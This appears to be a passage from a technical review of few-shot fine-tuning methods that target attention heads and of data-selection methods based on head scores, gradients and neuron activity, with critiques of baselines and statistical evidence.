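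One head had a large positive value only on the phishing task. At the end of the prompt, it attended only to the word "Phishing" in the labelled examples. On other tasks its attention had no clear pattern. Oikarinen and colleagues take it to be specialised for detecting phishing, but it attended only to "Phishing" whether or not the current link was a phishing link. Strengthening it may simply make "Phishing" a more likely answer to every question, which would help if the model had been giving that answer too rarely. Measuring the head's effect separately on phishing and harmless links would settle this.

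AHR also did less harm to performance on other tasks. After training on ten phishing examples, every other method made Llama-3.2-1B worse at phishing and the three remaining tasks. With 30 examples, AHR slightly improved performance on the other tasks, probably because it had strengthened heads that the tasks share.

### Adding a vector to selected heads

A factor can only strengthen or weaken what a head already contributes. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, add something new to the output of a few heads. If $c_h$ is the short vector that head $h$ has gathered before $W_O$ maps it back to the residual stream, their method has two steps:

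1. Train a scaling vector $s_h$ for every head, so that $c_h$ becomes $(1+s_h)\odot c_h$, with a penalty that keeps most of the entries small. Select the 3–10% of heads with the largest $s_h$.
2. Discard the scaling vectors and train an offset $v_h$ for each selected head on the same examples, so that $c_h$ becomes $c_h+v_h$.

With 10% of the heads in Llama 2-7B, the final model contains about 12,000 trained numbers, compared with 4.2 million for LoRA.

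Yin and colleagues compared their selected heads with random ones on three tasks: TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), MQuAKE (reasoning from a counterfactual premise) and CLUTRR (working out family relationships). Each task had between 134 and 326 training examples. Across three models, the selected heads averaged 73.4% and random heads 69.4%. The advantage was about 6 points on TruthfulQA and 5 on MQuAKE, but only 0.5 on CLUTRR. Heads selected for one task and used on another did significantly worse on TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, in some cases worse than random heads, while on CLUTRR the choice of heads made little difference.

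So selection helps, but offsets on random heads delivered nearly nine tenths of the improvement over the same models' average of about 38% on these tasks before training. This may be because an offset is the same for every input and token. After $W_O$, it adds the fixed vector $v_hW_O$ to the residual stream. All the offsets in a layer therefore add up to one fixed vector, and choosing heads only limits the directions it can point in. The heads still read and carry what they did before. Success with this method is good evidence that adding a small vector in the right direction can bring out an ability, but weaker evidence that the selected heads perform the task.

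The selected heads' advantage doesn't come only from the layers they are in. Yin and colleagues also chose heads at random while favouring the important layers, and these did worse than heads drawn evenly from the whole model.

*LoFiT* did better than LoRA on CLUTRR and MQuAKE with 100 examples or fewer, and about equally well with 300 to 1,000. It did slightly worse on tests of common sense and school maths. After training on TruthfulQA, it preserved the model's general knowledge better, averaging 60.5% on three other question sets, compared with 58.8% for LoRA and 60.0% for the model before fine-tuning.

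A later comparison is much less favourable to *LoFiT*. Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, tested several methods on 26 tasks with 200 examples each. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *LoFiT* averaged 56.2% on common-sense tasks, compared with 66.6% for LoRA. On a broad test of academic knowledge, *LoFiT* reached 27.8%, well below the model's 40.0% before fine-tuning. These figures are averages over five training settings. Averaging lowers the scores of methods that work well only when carefully tuned, which is fair if there are too few examples to tune with.

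Lai and colleagues' own method, JoLA, trains a factor and an offset together for each head, with a gate on each. A penalty closes the gates of heads that don't help, similar to the approach Voita and colleagues used to prune translation models. JoLA reached 70.6% on common sense and 47.0% on academic knowledge, ahead of LoRA on both. Lai and colleagues also found that offsets contributed more than factors. This is consistent with the results for AHR, which kept examples in the prompt. Those examples already specify the task, so strengthening the heads that attend to them may be enough. Without examples, an offset can supply the missing information about the task.

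### Heads that carry the task

A function vector is a summary of a task, computed from the outputs of certain heads while the model processes examples. Research on in-context learning had already found that adding this vector to the model's computation on a new prompt can make the model perform the task without examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, scored heads by how much of this task information they carry. Suppose the examples pair countries with their capitals. Average a head's output over many such prompts to get $\bar h$. Then shuffle the capitals so that the examples no longer show the task, insert $\bar h$ in place of the head's output, and measure the rise in the probability of the right answer $y$:

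$$S(h) = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\, h := \bar h) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

Yin and Steinhardt compared the highest-scoring function-vector heads with induction heads, which many researchers had considered the main mechanism of in-context learning. In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of each type overlapped little or not at all. But function-vector heads usually scored higher as induction heads than about 90% of all heads, and vice versa, so removing one type could remove part of the other. To separate the two, they replaced the outputs of one type with their averages while leaving the top heads of the other type unchanged.

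Removing function-vector heads still badly hurt accuracy on prompts with ten examples. In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads did little more harm than removing random heads. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally, so findings from very small models may not carry over to larger ones. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads earlier in pretraining, but none had changed in the other direction.

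Function-vector heads beat random heads in this test more clearly than the heads selected for *LoFiT* did. But Yin and Steinhardt removed heads from a model that was reading examples and didn't fine-tune anything, so their result doesn't show that these would be the best heads to train.

### Training heads to read the right labels

Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, did train heads involved in in-context learning, using a loss that ignores the model's answer. Each prompt contains four labelled examples and a new input. At the last token, the method checks how much attention each head gives to the four labels. For a head that gives them enough, the loss is

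$$a\sum_{i\in\text{wrong}}\alpha_i + b\sum_{i\in\text{right}}(1-\alpha_i)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight on label $i$, and a label is "right" if it matches the correct answer for the new input. Training changes only $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so it alters where heads read from but not what they carry. This is far more than a few numbers per head (6.8 million in all for Llama3-8B, with LoRA), but the head filter decides which heads the loss acts on.

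With 512 examples per task, average accuracy over eight classification tasks rose from 66.6% to 80.2% in Llama3-8B and from 67.6% to 79.6% in Falcon3-7B. Cho and colleagues tested the head filter by applying the loss to all heads instead. With the loss weights fixed in both cases, filtering raised accuracy by 9.7 points in Llama3-8B and 1.3 in Falcon3-7B, but gave no gain in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They did not compare the filtered heads with random ones, so even the gain in Llama3-8B could come from training fewer heads rather than from which heads were trained.

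Cho and colleagues call the selected heads induction heads, which seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads matter little. The conflict probably comes from different definitions. Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by their behaviour on random repeated tokens, while Cho and colleagues included any head that attends strongly to the labels. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the heads contributing most to function vectors also attend most strongly to the example answers, though several of them don't act as induction heads on random tokens. The filter therefore probably selects both induction heads and function-vector heads.

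Ordinary LoRA training on the model's answers was 0.05 to 5.8 points more accurate on the trained task than training on attention in all four models compared, but it took more than twice as long. Both methods lowered the models' scores on other tasks, though training on attention lowered them by 2.5 to 3.6 points less.

### Teaching the weights what the prompt does

In-context learning works well with very few examples, but the model has to process those examples every time it answers. Fine-tuning on the same examples removes that step, but Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) report in *IA2* that it doesn't have the same effect inside the model. They compared the outputs of each attention layer in the base model with examples in its prompt to those in a model fine-tuned on the same examples and prompted without them. The outputs were fairly similar in the early and late layers but differed in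 the middle ones.

This doesn't show that the two models rely on different heads. With examples in the prompt, heads also carry information about the examples themselves, so their outputs would differ even if the model handled the new input in the same way. But the difference suggested a training method. For each training example, Mishra and colleagues put all the other examples in the prompt, let the base model answer, and recorded its attention outputs $A_{\text{ICL}}$ at the answer tokens. They then trained LoRA additions to reproduce these outputs from the input alone, by minimising the squared difference

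$$\sum_i \lVert A_i - A_{\text{ICL},i}\rVert^2$$

where $A_i$ holds the outputs without examples in the prompt. Ordinary SFT on the correct answers followed. No step used any extra labelled data.

The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B with four examples:

| Task | In-context learning | SFT alone | IA2, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 85.4% | 65.2% | 90.4% |
| Financial sentiment | 63.6% | 67.4% | 78.7% |
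| True/false questions | 66.0% | 52.4% | 62.4% |
| School maths | 76.4% | 70.9% | 73.6% |
| Algebra | 60.4% | 50.4% | 55.3% |

IA2 improved on SFT alone in every row. It didn't always match in-context learning, especially in maths, though the gap there shrank as the number of examples rose from two to eight. Results varied widely between sets of examples, with a standard deviation of about 14 points on financial sentiment. Mishra and colleagues report results for the best of three learning rates, apparently chosen by test accuracy, and someone with only four labelled examples couldn't choose a rate that way.

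The benefit of adding the IA2 loss may not always come from matching internal activity. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was tested on school maths, SFT on the model's own in-context answers gave 28.2% accuracy. Training it to match the full probabilities of those answers gave 36.1%, nearly all the benefit of adding the IA2 loss to SFT, which gave 37.0%. On film reviews with eight examples, matching probabilities raised accuracy only from 52.3% to 55.9%, while SFT with the IA2 loss reached 66.9%.

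IA2 doesn't select heads, so it has no comparison with random heads. Mishra and colleagues suggest aligning only some layers as a next step. Aligning only the function-vector heads, with random heads as a control, would directly test whether those heads carry what the model fails to learn from fine-tuning on few examples.

### Scaling everything, or adding rank where connections change

(IA)³ is an older method that scales the model's internal activations without selecting heads. In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) train vectors that rescale the keys, the values and the MLP's inner activations in every layer. If the factors for one head's values are all equal, they have the same effect on that head as AHR. Rescaling the keys can also change which tokens the head attends to.

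With 20 to 70 examples per task, Liu and colleagues' full recipe did better than in-context learning with models up to 16 times larger. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to efficient fine-tuning, notes that (IA)³ trains about 0.02% of the parameters of T0-3B, their smaller model, and outperformed LoRA, which trained 16 times as many. In the AHR experiments, (IA)³ was no better than LoRA with ten examples. One reason for the difference may be that T0 had already been fine-tuned on many tasks written as prompts. Liu and colleagues also added losses that penalise wrong answers and correct for answer length, which raised the accuracy of full fine-tuning from 60.7% to 63.3%. Since (IA)³ adjusts every layer, its results don't show whether selected heads beat random ones.

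Wang and colleagues' LoRA variant selects layers rather than heads, giving a higher rank to the five layers whose connections change most. On average, it improved accuracy by 2.46% over ordinary LoRA with a similar number of parameters.

It also beat a version that gave the higher rank to five random layers. With ranks of 32 in the chosen layers and 8 elsewhere, the average over five arithmetic tasks was 92.6%, compared with 88.6% for random layers. Half of that gap comes from number sequences, where the chosen layers scored 92.2% and the random layers 81.7%. The random-layer control makes this better evidence that selecting layers helps than a comparison with ordinary LoRA alone. However, the method isn't suited to scarce data. Choosing the layers requires a complete fine-tuning run, and most of the tasks had 4,000 training examples.

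### Choosing a method

The sizes below are rough, because the studies used different models and tasks.

| Examples | Task and model | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 30 | Short labels, a model that uses examples well | In-context learning without training |
| Up to about 50 | Short labels, a weaker model | AHR, with examples in the prompt |
| 4 to 16 | Short answers, but examples in every prompt cost too much | IA2, then SFT |
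| 2 to 16 | Maths or other long answers | In-context learning, with IA2 if prompts must be short |
| About 100 to 300 | Short answers or short texts | LoRA and JoLA, compared by cross-validation |
| More than about 300 | Most tasks | LoRA |
| Thousands | Arithmetic or similar tasks, with time for two training runs | LoRA with higher rank where connections change |

Two considerations can matter more than the number of examples when choosing a method. If the model must stay good at other tasks, AHR, *LoFiT* or attention training is safer than LoRA. If the base model lacks part of the skill, such as passing the result of one step to the next, scaling the existing heads cannot add it, and LoRA is the better choice even with little data. Oikarinen and colleagues found in early trials that AHR worked better for simple outputs such as labels than for tasks requiring fine control over the text.

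The baseline for any method should be the model without fine-tuning, given the same examples in its prompt, and cross-validation should include "no training" as an option. Anyone who selects heads should also train several random sets with the same number of heads. If the random sets do as well, the selection step is unnecessary, and its examples and computing time are better used to tune the learning rate.

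## Choosing training data by the heads it engages

When a task has few labelled examples, public data may still exercise some of the skills it requires. Zhao and colleagues used head scores to choose from such data, first by setting the proportions of basic tasks in a mixture and then by picking individual examples. Both applications also test the reuse explanation, because if a task relies on certain heads, training on other data that engages those heads should help.

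### Mixing basic tasks by regression weight

The first procedure reuses the regression that fits the changes in head scores on a complex task as a weighted sum of the changes on basic tasks. Zhao and colleagues keep the two basic tasks with the largest weights and divide a budget of $N$ examples between them:

$$n_i = N\,\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

If the mixture has 1,000 examples and the two tasks have weights of 0.6 and 0.3, the first task gets $1{,}000 \times 0.6/0.9 \approx 667$ examples and the second gets 333. The model trains on this mixture first, then on the small set of complex examples.

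A regression weight depends on the size of the changes in head scores as well as the task's relevance, so it isn't really a quantity of data. If fine-tuning on the first task changed every head score by twice as much, the task's weight would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 and its share from 667 examples to 500, though it would be just as relevant. The weights are also hard to estimate when the basic tasks have similar patterns of change. If the changes on two tasks have a correlation of 0.97, the standard error of each weight is about four times what it would be for uncorrelated tasks.

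For the test, Zhao and colleagues chose Chinese school maths from a dataset called MathBench, because the Llama models were fairly weak in Chinese. The regression picked GSM8K, which is school maths in English, and RefGPT, a set of Chinese dialogues about facts. Of the 358 MathBench questions, 100 served for training and 258 for testing. The random mixtures in the table combine the same two datasets, and their scores are averages over five runs:

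| Model | No training | 100 MathBench examples | Random mixture, then the 100 | Regression mixture, then the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 28.68% | 31.78% | 33.82% | 36.82% |
| Llama2-7B | 29.07% | 36.43% | 34.51% | 40.70% |
| Llama3-8B | 50.39% | 52.33% | 51.16% | 55.03% |

Models trained on the regression mixture answered 13, 11 and 7 more questions correctly than those trained on the 100 examples alone. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, or 8 questions. The standard error of the difference depends on how many questions the two models answer differently. If they differ on 20% of the test, or 52 questions, it is about $\sqrt{52} \approx 7$ questions. The gain for Llama-7B would then be nearly two standard errors, and the gain for Llama3-8B only one. All three gains have the same sign, which helps, but the models answered the same questions, so these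 aren't three independent tests.

The regression mixture also adds a stage of training, so the random mixture is the fairer comparison. The regression mixture beats it by 3.0, 6.2 and 3.9 points, or about 8, 16 and 10 questions. Extra data alone doesn't explain these gaps, because the random mixtures left Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B slightly worse than the 100 examples did. But the random scores are averages of five runs, which don't show how much the runs varied, and the regression scores appear to come from one run each. Even if the proportions made no difference, a single regression run would beat all five random runs one time in six.

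This comparison tests only the proportions, because both mixtures use the datasets the regression picked. Someone asked to improve a model's Chinese maths would probably choose a maths dataset and a Chinese one without looking at any heads. An equal split between those two would have been a useful baseline.

### Ranking public examples by their patterns

The second procedure is for cases where the ideal training data is private and only a small imitation of it is available. Zhao and colleagues compute the activation pattern for this small target set and for every public example, apparently in a model already fine-tuned on the target set. They then keep the $m$ public examples $x$ with the highest values of

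$$\mathrm{Corr}\big(AP^{\text{target}},\, AP^{x}\big)$$

They tested this on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The targets were maths, physics, chemistry and biology, and the training questions came from outside the target subject. The table gives the average accuracy on the four targets, with the selected questions first and an equal number of random ones second:

| Training questions | Llama-7B | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B |
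|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.00% | 35.08% | 56.75% |
| 100 | 31.66 / 30.33% | 39.05 / 37.06% | 57.39 / 56.19% |
| 300 | 36.15 / 32.81% | 40.51 / 37.62% | 57.95 / 56.37% |
| 500 | 39.09 / 34.68% | 40.70 / 37.95% | 57.51 / 56.19% |

Training on the selected questions gave higher scores than training on random ones in all nine comparisons, by 1.2 to 4.4 points. If each target had about 500 test questions, the four-subject average would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. Noise could then explain the gains in Llama3-8B, but would less easily explain the largest gains in Llama-7B. The question format doesn't explain the gains, because the random questions were multiple choice too.

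However, random questions from unrelated subjects are a weak baseline. MMLU also covers subjects such as astronomy and electrical engineering, so a search for words like "force" and "voltage" would find many useful questions for a physics test. Zhao and colleagues did not compare their ranking with such a search or with any other measure of similarity.

The ranking may also favour examples whose head scores are less noisy, whatever their subject. Scores from a single example are noisy, and some heads matter for nearly every task. If each example's pattern were one shared pattern plus noise, the least noisy examples would have the highest correlations. Subtracting the pool's average pattern from every example before computing the correlations would reduce this problem.

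### Selection by gradients

A more direct approach is to estimate how much training on each candidate would help the target task. In the linear view of fine-tuning, a small training step on one example lowers the loss on another if their gradients point in similar directions, so the best candidates are those whose gradients align with the target's. The best-known method of this kind is *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024). *LESS* first trains LoRA on a random 5% of the pool, saving four checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it computes every example's gradient and compresses it to 8,192 numbers by random projection. It compares only the gradients' directions, because short answers tend to have larger gradients and would otherwise dominate the selection.

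From a pool of 270,000 examples, they selected 5% for each of three targets and trained Llama-2-7B on them:

| Target | Random | Word matching (BM25) | Hidden states | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 47.6 | 45.0 | 50.2 |
| TyDiQA (questions in nine languages) | 52.7 | 52.7 | 46.8 | 56.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 38.9 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 41.5 |

One case suggests why gradients can do better than surface similarity. Given a Bengali question to answer from a passage, word matching and hidden states picked other Bengali texts, including one about detecting hate speech. LESS, which uses gradients, picked an English example of the same task.

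Zhao and colleagues' ranking is closely related to LESS. A head score is the slope of the loss as the head becomes stronger, so an example's activation pattern is the gradient of its loss with respect to one strength factor per head. If the scores keep their signs, the correlation between two patterns roughly measures whether strengthening the same heads would help both examples. For Llama3-8B, this reduces each example to 1,024 numbers, which don't capture any benefit from changing what the heads read or from changing the MLP layers. Zhao and colleagues cite LESS but didn't compare their selection with it.

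Head scores offer no obvious saving over LESS at a single checkpoint, since both need a backward pass for every candidate. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, avoid that pass by using only the gradient of the final matrix, which turns the last hidden vector $h_t$ into word scores. For a predicted distribution $p_t$ and a correct token $y_t$, this gradient is

$$\sum_t (p_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^T$$

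where $e_{y_t}$ is one for the correct token and zero for all others. A forward pass supplies everything in the formula. Extracting these features took about an eighteenth of the time that LESS needed. Across four models and five tasks, the final scores differed from those of LESS by 1.3 points on average, in either direction, compared with 2.6 points between LESSER and random selection. So a selection can perform much like LESS without scoring any individual head.

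Gradients are not always the best features for choosing data either. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz et al., 2026) compared LESS gradients, hidden states and embeddings from a separate text encoder, using the same selection rule for each. With Llama-2-7B, gradients gave the best results on three of five tasks. Hidden states were best on school maths, and random selection was competitive on coding when more examples were selected. When the examples came from a different pool, hidden states and text embeddings matched or beat gradients on the final tests. A low loss on the target examples also didn't guarantee high accuracy.

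### Selection by internal activity

Several recent methods use attention heads to choose data, though none repeats Zhao and colleagues' ranking. *CircuitSeer* (2025) looks for difficult maths problems. It tests each head of a small model by spreading the head's attention evenly over all earlier tokens, and keeps the heads where this raises the loss most. It then scores each problem by how unevenly these heads distribute their attention over its tokens, and samples problems in proportion to their scores.

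Choosing 10% of a pool of 196,000 problems by the heads they engage raised four models' average scores by 1.2 to 3.3 points compared with choosing problems at random. The other baselines were training loss, a quality rating, topic diversity and instruction difficulty, so this result doesn't show whether heads are better than embeddings or gradients for choosing data.

Problem length could explain part of the gain. The printed formula sums the attention each token gives, which is always one, so the intended quantity must be the attention each token *receives*. Many heads put much of their attention on the first token. If that token receives half of the attention from each of $n$ tokens, its total is $n/2$, and the variance over all tokens is at least roughly $n/4$. A problem twice as long would then get about twice the score. *AttentionInfluence* (2025), which uses heads to select pretraining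 text, reports that its method tends to select longer texts. Random samples of matching length would be a better control for both methods.

In *From Parameters to Data*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present P2D, a method that uses the same attention heads to choose the training data and to limit which weights are trained. They first fine-tune a model for 20 steps on 100 examples and select the 10% of heads whose weights changed most by their measure. They then place candidate examples in prompts and score each one by combining the model's accuracy with the attention the example gets from those heads. Finally, they train only the selected heads on the top-scoring 10% of examples.

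Chen and colleagues report a gain of 8.3 points over strong baselines, but the gain reflects both the choice of data and the restriction to a few heads. Selecting heads by weight change is also risky, because there is evidence that the heads that change most are often not the ones that matter.

*Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares neuron activity more directly with embeddings and gradients as a basis for choosing data. Its method, NAIT, finds the main direction in which neuron activity shifts over the course of target examples and selects candidates that are strongly active in that direction. On the target task itself, NAIT beat LESS, which uses gradients, by 2.5 points on TyDiQA and 0.7 on BBH, but lost by 0.3 on MMLU. It beat embeddings on all three, but these were averages of the model's input vectors for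 single tokens, which ignore word order. A dedicated text encoder would be a stronger baseline.

In another comparison, NAIT did worse than random selection. Le (2026), in *Support or Magnitude?*, trained three small models on 30,000 of 100,000 examples and ranked six selection methods on five tests. Random selection had an average rank of 2.73 (lower is better) and NAIT 3.40. A method that multiplies each neuron's activity by its gradient, much as Zhao and colleagues do for heads, ranked 3.20. Le's own method, which favours examples whose positive influence is spread over many MLP outputs, ranked 2.27 by each model's best checkpoint. When Le averaged the checkpoints, its lead was small, with a rank of 2.73 against 2.87 for random selection. Random selection may have done well partly because each method selected almost a third of the examples.

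Raw neuron activity can also make unrelated examples look alike. In *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations*, Ma, Shang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a neuron that responds to both academic citations and web requests. They therefore use a sparse autoencoder to separate one layer's activity into more specific features, and select the examples whose features overlap most with those of the target task.

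In all five combinations of model and data pool, the method had a higher average than LESS, text embeddings and word matching. This is the best evidence here that selecting data by internal activity can beat those alternatives. However, it beat the next-best selection method by only 0.4 to 1.2 points, and in three of the five combinations that method used simple word statistics.

### An experiment that would decide

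Head-score patterns have not been shown to select better data than text embeddings or gradients. The experiment by Nayak and colleagues provides a good model for testing this. Every method would get the same pool, target examples, selection rule, budget and training recipe, and only the features would differ:

| Features to compare with head scores | What it would mean if head scores did better |
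|---|---|
| Word counts and embeddings from a good text encoder | Heads provide useful information that the text alone doesn't |
| LESS and output-layer gradients | One number per head is a better summary than a broader gradient |
| Gradients projected onto random directions, as many as there are heads | Heads matter in their own right, beyond giving a short summary of the gradient |

In *Train on Validation (ToV)*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025) propose another simple alternative. They fine-tune the model on the target examples and choose the candidates on which its predictions change most, which requires no gradients for the candidates.

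The tasks should include cases where choosing data by similar wording and choosing it by similar skills would give different training sets. For Chinese maths, the pool could contain English maths and Chinese texts on other subjects, but no Chinese maths. The baselines should include training on the target examples alone and training on random examples matched for length. With 2,000 test questions, the difference in accuracy between two models would have a standard error of about one percentage point if exactly one of them was right on 20% of the questions. Each method would also need several training runs, because differences between seeds add to this error.

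The comparison should also include the compute used to select the data. Scoring heads requires a backward pass through the large model for every candidate, while a small text encoder needs only a forward pass, so the encoder is the better choice if both methods select equally useful data.
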